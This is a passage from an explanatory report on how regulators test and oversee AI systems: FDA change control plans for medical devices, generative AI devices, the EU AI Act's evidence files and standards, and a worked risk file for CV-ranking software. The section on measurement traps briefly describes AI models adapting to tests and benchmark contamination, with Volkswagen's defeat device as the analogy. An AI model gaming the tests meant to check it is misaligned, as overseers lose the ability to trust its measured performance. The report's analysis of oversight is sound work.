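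Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the manufacturer runs both versions on the same recordings. If b emergencies set off only the original's alarm and c set off only the new version's, the change in sensitivity is (c − b)/n for n emergencies, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

| | 400 emergencies | 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original detects (b) | 16 | 40 |
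| Only the new version detects (c) | 12 | 30 |
| Change in sensitivity | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| 95% interval | −3.6 to +1.6 | −2.6 to +0.6 |
| Stays within the 3-point margin? | Not shown | Yes |

Both tests measure the same loss, but the smaller test can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points, so the manufacturer can't release the update based on that test. A fixed margin therefore rewards manufacturers for testing more. The monitor's limit for Upstart penalized more testing, because it shrank as Upstart tested on more data.

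FDA wants manufacturers to test a new version against both the original and the most recent version. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points and pass, given large enough tests, and the device would end up 10 points worse than the one the agency approved. With both comparisons, the second update would fail because it would be 4 points below the original.

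### What falls outside the plan

Even a change that improves a device can need a new submission. In the agency's example, the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the plan for an app that analyses skin lesions covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves.

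A planned change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the test method. In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition). It would probably need a new submission, because a manufacturer that could choose a new standard after retraining could choose one that makes the product look better than it is.

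The rules on repeated tests are weaker. A manufacturer may test again after a failure if the manufacturer itself judges that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Suppose a retrained model is no better than the old one and has a 2.5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck. With ten attempts on fresh data, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. If the attempts reuse the same data, developers may also gradually learn what is in the test, and the agency asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

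The agency doesn't normally see the test results before a planned update reaches patients. The manufacturer keeps them in its records and summarises the changes if it later makes a new submission. Public documents should describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, though manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. The system is stricter than Ontario's because an outsider approves the test and the pass mark beforehand, but the manufacturer still judges whether the update passes.

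An early example is Caption Guidance, which the agency authorised in February 2020 with a plan for future changes. The software shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. Narang and colleagues (2021) had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan 240 patients with it. Cardiologists judged the pictures good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients, and the right ventricle in 92.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the right ventricle figure is about 88% to 95%. A later version that scored 90% could be equally good or slightly worse, so the manufacturer needs to set an acceptable margin before the test.

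### The 2025 draft guidance

A change control plan builds on the evidence for the original device. For that evidence, FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and that developers have no access to the test data. The agency suggests that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. A model can learn to recognise a particular hospital's scanner instead of the disease, and a test at the same hospital wouldn't reveal this.

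Manufacturers should report accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, and the agency generally doesn't accept a main result that ignores sampling uncertainty. If the goal is to detect at least 85% of cases, a device that detects 180 of 200 cases (90%) passes narrowly, because its interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4% and the low end is just above the goal.

The draft also covers devices that reject difficult cases. Suppose two skin apps use the same model, which is right about 95% of 800 clear photographs and 60% of 200 difficult ones. An app that assesses all of them is right 88% of the time. If the other app rejects the difficult photographs as "low quality", its developer can report 95% accuracy, although the app gives a correct answer for only 76% of the photographs users take. The agency recommends counting the rejected cases as failures in a separate worst-case analysis.

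When a tool assists a doctor, the manufacturer may need to test the doctor and the device together. In a reader study, for example, radiologists interpret the same kind of images with and without the software. Buyers of AI scribes lacked this kind of evidence. They relied on doctors to correct the drafts but did not measure how often doctors did so.

The draft is less demanding about what happens after approval. It explains that performance can deteriorate as patients, equipment or users change, and recommends that manufacturers look for such changes. But the FDA generally doesn't require 510(k) submissions to include a monitoring plan. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may not produce any single event that someone would report. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, as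 Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The year before, it was on FDA's second-tier list. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two trade associations had objected that the draft partly repeated existing guidance. The final version will be only a recommendation, and manufacturers can meet the legal requirements in other ways.

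### Results by patient group

The FDA wants manufacturers to analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, because a good average can hide poor results in one group. But a group needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. For other groups, a "reasonable" number of patients is enough.

Suppose the 200 cases above include 20 Black patients and the device detects the disease in 18 of them. The detection rate is 90% both for Black patients and for everyone else, but at 95% confidence the device might be missing as many as 30% of cases among Black patients. The manufacturer would need 200 Black patients with the disease to get a confidence interval as narrow as the overall one. Requiring that for every group would make many trials impractical, especially for rare diseases. A summary that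 printed the interval next to each group's result would at least show hospitals how uncertain that result is.

Hospitals have rarely been able to find out what kinds of patients an AI device was tested on. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public documents for 692 AI devices that the agency authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% didn't give their age. At most about 25 of the 692 could therefore have reported accuracy by race. Manufacturers may have given the agency more detail than they published, but hospitals can't use unpublished detail to check whether a device works for their own patients.

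The draft would improve this if manufacturers followed it. It recommends that public summaries describe the demographics of the training and test data and compare them with those of the intended patients. It suggests a "model card", a short standard description that also lists known biases and groups with too little data.

### Why generative devices fit badly

The alarm software either sounds an alarm or doesn't, and doctors can establish whether the patient was in danger. A hospital discharge letter has no single correct version, so reviewers have to judge each statement and will sometimes disagree. The same input can also produce a different letter the next day.

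This makes re-measurement expensive. Suppose a change control plan requires reviewers to detect whether an update raises the share of letters with a severe hallucination from 1% to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, they would need to read about 2,300 letters from each version. At the £10 a note that Tortus paid for two doctors, this would cost about £46,000 per update. An automatic grader would be cheaper, but when severe hallucinations are this rare, its false alarms could outnumber the real errors.

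The device maker also may not control the changes. Many generative products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. A plan must describe specific changes in advance, but the device maker may not know what its supplier will change. The device maker could pay to keep using the old version, but only until the supplier withdraws it. Or its plan could allow any new model that passes the same tests, and whether a model was allowed would then depend entirely on those tests. If the test had been Mount Sinai's planted falsehoods, a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have failed under the default prompt and passed with a one-line caution.

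The FDA's advisory committee on digital health took up these problems at its first meeting, in 2024, which covered generative AI devices from development to use. It met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. The meetings haven't yet led to binding rules, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

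### The 2026 proposals

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, not draft guidance, on generative AI devices. In its announcement, the agency acknowledged that these devices may carry risks that earlier AI devices do not (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about AI agents. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

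The paper proposes ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). A program that drafts a letter for a doctor to check would rank low on independence, and one that ordered drugs by itself would rank high on both. This resembles the usual combination of probability and severity, with independence used as a proxy for the chance that nobody stops the error. The proxy is imperfect because a doctor who signs every draft unread adds no protection, even if the software is rated low on independence.

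A second idea is to assess generative devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, by testing their competence in a field instead of every possible task. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls this a competency-based approach. It is attractive because nobody can list every question a clinician might ask a chatbot. But an examiner can infer a lot from a sample of a doctor's answers because human skills tend to go together. A doctor who can treat a complicated heart attack will also notice that a disease in the notes doesn't exist. The same inference may fail for a model, since GPT-5 could have passed many medical exams and still accepted 65% of Mount Sinai's invented details.

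The third proposal would let the developer of a foundation model file technical information with the agency for device makers to rely on. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file could give reviewers information that a device maker can't obtain from its supplier, but it would help with updates only if the supplier also had to report them before they took effect.

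### Live testing in the UK's AI Airlock

British regulators have some early evidence on how a pass mark for a generative product might work. In the AI Airlock, companies test new medical AI with the medicines regulator, the MHRA, before the rules for such products are settled. An automatic check from one participant, Tortus, removed 86% of hallucinations from AI-written notes in simulation but only 55% in live consultations. Under a change control plan that required a reduction of at least 70%, the check would have passed in simulation but failed in live consultations.

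Acceptance tests for generative devices probably need to include real consultations, perhaps with a small release before a full one. The MHRA's advice to design monitoring from the start also goes further than the US draft, which leaves monitoring plans optional for most 510(k) devices. In October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials in Boston discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

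### Decision support that needs no review

None of these rules apply to software that isn't legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
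- the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that looks for tumours in scans therefore needs review, while one that reads a patient's record and suggests treatments, with the relevant guideline attached, may not. Until January 2026, the agency treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of several options, as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

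There is a reasonable case for this. Under the old interpretation, a developer might have had to show a second-best treatment just to avoid regulation, which helps nobody. The doctor remains responsible, and review costs money that small developers may not have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to also exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device from its plans for generative AI.

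The case against it is that a recommendation can qualify for the exclusion because doctors are able to check it, even if they don't. Doctors may scrutinize a single answer less than a list, because a list forces them to choose. A language model's recommendations are also harder to check, because the model can cite a real guideline for something the guideline doesn't recommend, just as the legal research tools cited real cases for claims the cases didn't support. And if the patient's record contains a false diagnosis, a doctor who reads the same record may find both the recommendation and the reasons for it sound.

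A hospital that buys such software gets no public summary of test results and no assurance that anyone will test the next version against the first. If it wants that evidence, it has to require testing and notice of updates in the contract or test the software itself. It still has a duty under section 1557 to look for discrimination, because that rule covers decision support tools whether or not they are medical devices.

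## The European Union's AI Act and the evidence file it requires

A US company whose decision support software falls outside the device rules doesn't have to show anyone its test results. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers much more software. It applies the methods of product safety law, long used for toys and lifts, to AI in medicine, hiring, credit, welfare, education and policing. The provider of a "high-risk" system has to measure the system's risks, reduce them and keep the evidence in a file that the authorities can demand.

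The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a medical device or other product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex III would probably have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check. Providers can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but they can never exempt one that profiles people. The European Commission has released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

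### What providers must test and record

Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse it could reasonably expect. It must first remove or reduce these risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures against what remains, and finally give deployers information and training. A provider therefore can't just tell users to check the output if it could have fixed the fault. The residual risk from each hazard, and from all of them together, must be "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

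Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A maximum error rate would be one such threshold. The Act doesn't set a minimum sample size. It also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the measured error rate or to the upper end of its confidence interval.

Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. This can require sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, which European data protection law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers use such data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including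 synthetic data, would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception now also covers deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, but it doesn't oblige them to test for bias.

One safeguard bars any other party from accessing the sensitive data. Read strictly, this prevents an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same records. The journalists had the same difficulty in Amsterdam.

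Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The full evidence belongs in the technical documentation required by Article 11. Annex IV lists its contents, which include:

- the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory effects, with an explanation of why they are suitable;
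- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used;
- a description of the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after release.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if someone has died. A breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, so illegal discrimination by hiring software could count. But a single rejection seldom reveals discrimination, so a provider that doesn't monitor results by group will find little of it to report.

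### Who checks the file

For most systems on the Annex III list, nobody outside the company checks the file before the product goes on sale. The provider does its own assessment, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. On that list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. Medical devices and other Annex I products follow the procedures in the laws for those products, which often involve a notified body.

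This is close to what Ontario did when it accepted vendors' declarations, except that false declarations are riskier in Europe. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file, order corrections and take a product off the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). A rejected job applicant has no right to see the documentation, but equality bodies can obtain it if they need it for their work. Under the 2026 amendments, they request it through the market surveillance authority.

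An authority still needs a reason to ask for the evidence file. New York's inspectors missed most of the possible violations of the city's hiring law, and European authorities could be just as passive.

If a provider substantially modifies its system, it has to repeat the assessment. Changes that it planned, tested and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the change control plans for US medical devices, except that a company that makes hiring software approves its own plan.

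### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The EU postponed both because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The European Union has now fixed these dates in law:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
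| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies for years without an evidence file, as long as the design stays the same. If it later finds that the tool disadvantages women, a thorough redesign to fix the problem would end the exemption. The rule therefore gives software companies a reason not to fix serious faults, though it is reasonable for a product like a lift, which a manufacturer can't easily rebuild once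 it is installed.

The amendments also let smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which must still cover everything in Annex IV.

### The standards that fill in the details

The AI Act leaves the methods to technical standards. The European Commission requested these from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Using a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

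Only one of the three standards that matter most here is finished. *EN 18286* describes a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its development, testing and documentation. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14. A quality management system shows that a company has a procedure for testing its products, not that the products passed, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "this standard changes everything" is an exaggeration.

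The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft ("pr" marks a provisional text). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version of May 2026, takes much of its structure from medical device practice. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The provider's work falls into these steps:

1. Set the acceptability criteria, both for individual risks and for the overall residual risk.
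2. Identify the hazards and the ways they could lead to harm, then estimate and evaluate the risks.
3. Write a test plan that gives the objectives, methods and schedule, and carry it out.
4. Apply controls according to a hierarchy, and verify that they work.
5. Evaluate the residual risk of each hazard, then of the whole system.
6. Collect and review information after release, and act on it.

The records of these steps make up the risk management file. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so a provider that follows every step still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

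National standards bodies have been consulting on the draft since May. Germany's consultation ran until November 11, 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists March 30, 2027, as the publication date. If the Commission then takes three months to publish the reference, as it did for EN 18286, providers will have about five months to apply the standard before the Annex III rules start.

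The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is further behind. A working draft circulated in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and Germany lists a draft edition for November. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the standard's scope as bias from data and from design choices, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That last phrase may be a weakness, because an evaluator who looks only for departures from the specification will miss a fault in the specification itself. The US hospital algorithm, for example, met its specification, which was to predict cost.

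Until the new standard is ready, providers can use older documents on bias, including a 2024 technical specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, though *Standardised bias?* points out that the specification is not a standard.

### A file for a CV-ranking system

Suppose a company sells software that reads a CV and a job advertisement, scores the applicant from 0 to 100, and recommends applicants who score 60 or more. It also writes a short summary of each CV. The figures in this example are invented. The intended use is to help a recruiter who also reads the CVs. A foreseeable misuse is for a busy recruiter to read only the recommended applicants' CVs, so the company estimates the risks assuming this happens.

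The file has to cover many hazards. The table shows three, and every threshold applies to the upper end of the 95% interval.

| | Qualified women rejected | False statements in summaries | Foreign names marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Women lose interviews they deserve | Employers reject people, or hire them, on false information | Applicants lose interviews because of their origin |
| Metric | False negative rate for women minus the rate for men | Share of summaries with a false statement that could change the decision | Share of CVs that lose a recommendation under a foreign name, minus the share that gain one |
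| Threshold | 5 points | 1% | 1 point |
| Justification | Recruiters' own gap was 7 points | Recruiters' own rate was 1.2% | Smallest effect the test can reliably exclude |
| Test data | 1,000 qualified women, 1,000 qualified men | 1,000 summaries | 3,000 CVs, each with a local and a foreign name |
| Result | 8.0 points (4.2 to 11.8) | 1.8% (1.1% to 2.8%) | 1.4 points (0.8 to 2.0) |
| Control | Stop scoring unbroken employment | Delete statements with no matching passage in the CV | Remove names before scoring |
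| New test data | 2,000 qualified women, 2,000 qualified men | 2,000 summaries | 3,000 new CVs |
| New result | 2.0 points (−0.6 to 4.6) | 0.4% (0.2% to 0.8%) | 0 |
| Residual risk | Up to 46 extra rejections per 1,000 qualified women | Up to 8 false summaries per 1,000 | Other signs of origin remain |
| Monitoring trigger | Women's impact ratio below 0.88 in any quarter | 4 or more in a monthly sample of 300 | Any update to the model or the name filter |

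For the first hazard, a panel of recruiters judged who was qualified without seeing the software's scores. The software rejected 300 of the 1,000 qualified women and 220 of the 1,000 qualified men. It had learned to favour careers without gaps, so the company removed career gaps from its inputs. In a second test, on a larger sample of new applications, the software rejected 24% of the qualified women and 22% of the qualified men, and the sample was large enough to show that the gap was below the company's limit. With only 1,000 people of each sex, the confidence interval for the same 2-point gap would have reached 5.7 points, and the software would have failed.

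The provider can also use these results in the accuracy declaration. The instructions for use can state that the software recommends 78% of qualified men and 76% of qualified women, which is more informative for an employer than a single figure of 77%.

The control for the second hazard failed at first. Deleting every unsupported statement reduced the false ones, but the software also deleted true statements that were worded differently in the CV. The share of summaries that omitted a required qualification rose from 3% to 5.5%, above the company's separate limit of 5%. The company then had the software copy required qualifications from the CV. In another test, on 2,000 new summaries, omissions were back at 3% and false statements were at the 0.4% shown in the table. The company keeps the failed version in the file to explain the final design.

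The third threshold differs from the other two because the acceptable effect is zero: a name should never affect a recommendation. The 1 point allows for sampling error, not for discrimination, and the company should explain this in the file. Otherwise a reader might conclude that the company considers it acceptable to reject one person in a hundred for having a foreign name.

The company uses the impact ratio for monitoring because the metric from the first test depends on knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers don't find that out. At release, the software recommended 50% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.94. If 5,000 people of each sex apply each quarter and nothing changes, chance alone would push the ratio below the trigger of 0.88 less than once in 1,000 quarters. If the true ratio fell to 0.85, the measured ratio would fall below the trigger in about 95%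 of quarters. The employers have to supply the figures, so the company needs them to agree to this in the sales contract.

Someone must still judge the overall residual risk, because a woman who was educated abroad and took a career break may face several small disadvantages at once, each within its own limit. The company could run a separate test for such applicants, but there will be fewer of them, so the intervals will be wider.

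### Whether a standard can set a limit for discrimination

If 100,000 qualified women a year apply to employers that use this software, the 2-point gap means that it rejects about 2,000 more of them than it would if its error rate were the same for women and men. At the upper end of the interval, the number is 4,600. The software meets its threshold, but it isn't obvious why anyone should accept 2,000 lost interviews, or what entitles the provider to accept them on the women's behalf.

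Setting limits of this kind is easier in medicine, at least when the patient who bears the risk of a treatment is also the one who benefits. With hiring software, the employer saves time while the harm falls on the rejected applicant. No single number can separate legal gaps from illegal ones either, because under European equality law a neutral practice that disadvantages women is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. A gap of 2 points could therefore be illegal if the provider could easily have removed it, while a gap of 6 points could be legal if it came from a skill that the job truly requires.

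The recruiters' 7-point gap is a weak justification for the same reason. It shows that the software may improve on current practice, which is a good argument for using it. But if the recruiters' gap results from illegal discrimination, a smaller amount of the same discrimination is still illegal.

Another objection is that the standards are written by CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies whose members aren't elected. DIN charged at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft on which it was consulting the public. However, CEN-CENELEC says the European Trade Union Confederation has contributed actively to prEN 18228.

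The draft avoids the worst version of the problem by not setting a level. If it had allowed a gap of 5 points, providers might have treated any gap up to 5 points as acceptable. Instead, an informative, non-binding annex covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the decision to the company that profits from leniency.

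I don't expect a better standard to solve this, because the decision is political and legal, but a standard can make the decision visible.

Once a provider has written down a limit of 5 points and the reasons for it, an equality body can challenge both, and a court can ask why the provider didn't choose a version with a smaller gap. The standard could help by requiring providers to record the alternatives they tested, as some US lenders do, and to consult people who represent the applicants before setting the limit.

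### When the measure becomes the target

The third column of the table can mislead. Once the software removes names before scoring, changing a name can't change the score, so the name test is no longer useful. It will give zero every time, even if the software still marks people down for a foreign school or for listing Turkish as a first language. Comparing rejection rates could reveal such a problem. Suppose the company asks applicants to volunteer their ethnic background and finds 300 qualified applicants from minorities. The software rejects 87 of them (29%), compared with 220 of 1,000 other qualified applicants (22%). The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 12.7.

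*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, argues that this is a general weakness of AI oversight. People who know how others will judge them work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The paper argues that AI makes the problem worse, because a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that several standard tests had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

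The argument is strongest for general models that learn from the internet, where published tests circulate. The CV software can't learn from confidential applications that its developers keep out of training, but the developers can still adapt to the test by choosing a convenient metric or trying versions until one passes.

Gasser and colleagues credit the AI Act with requiring monitoring and incident reports after release, but object that it leaves open what to do when the monitoring stops working. They recommend using several metrics that constrain one another, having independent reviewers check whether each metric still serves its purpose, and adding sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless someone revalidates it. For hiring, they suggest measuring accuracy, equal selection rates and stability across sets of applicants.

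A sunset clause would have helped here, because the company should have stopped using the name test to measure ethnic bias on the day it started removing names, and used the comparison with volunteers instead. The impact ratio needs a similar check, because it could stay at 0.94 while the software recommended fewer qualified women and more unqualified ones. Repeating the panel test every year would reveal such a change.

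The paper goes too far in favouring procedures over numbers fixed in advance. Without a fixed number, a provider can discuss a bad result indefinitely and never fail. The paper cites the FDA's change control plans as an example of oversight that can be revised, but those plans work largely because the manufacturer commits to the test and the pass mark before it sees the result. Revision is also risky because a provider that may retire a metric will be tempted to retire the one it is failing. A sensible compromise is to fix the thresholds for each release and let outsiders review the metrics between releases.

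### Why many chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules

The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, not by how often they are wrong. A legal research tool is on the Annex III list if a court uses it to research or interpret the law, but generally not if a law firm does, even though the tool hallucinates at the same rate in both settings. A general chatbot that answers medical questions usually isn't a medical device unless its provider intends it for a medical purpose. The main duty for such chatbots is to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system.

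Advertising and sales statements count towards a system's intended purpose, as the instructions do. A chatbot marketed to employers for ranking applicants is therefore high-risk, even if the provider leaves that use out of the instructions.

This approach can reasonably be defended because people use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes, and its provider couldn't set a meaningful error threshold for all of them. A rate of false statements that is harmless in birthday poems could kill someone in discharge letters. But providers know that millions of people ask chatbots about their health, and the high-risk rules don't require a threshold, test or file for those answers.

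Separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap. Providers must document how they tested these models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

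Hallucination and discrimination have an uncertain place in these rules. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, examine the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help providers comply. It names four systemic risks that providers must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
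- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The code mentions fundamental rights among the broader types of risk that providers should consider, so a provider could identify large-scale discrimination as a further systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will do this often.

The Act's definition is another obstacle, because a systemic risk must be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that the risk must therefore be clearly greater in those models than in others. A fault equally common in old and new models would not qualify, however much harm it did. Whether a risk has grown can also depend on the prompt, as it did when Mount Sinai compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

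They propose separating two decisions that the Act combines. Regulators would first decide whether a risk could harm society on a large scale, whatever model it came from. They could then limit the heaviest duties to large models or large companies for practical reasons, without implying that smaller models are safe. This would be clearer, but someone would still have to set a hallucination threshold for medical advice by testing the chatbot on medical questions and deciding how many false answers are acceptable.

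An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs may change the system's intended purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It can do so with a sentence in its terms of use, and the employer would then have to produce the evidence file without the original provider's help.
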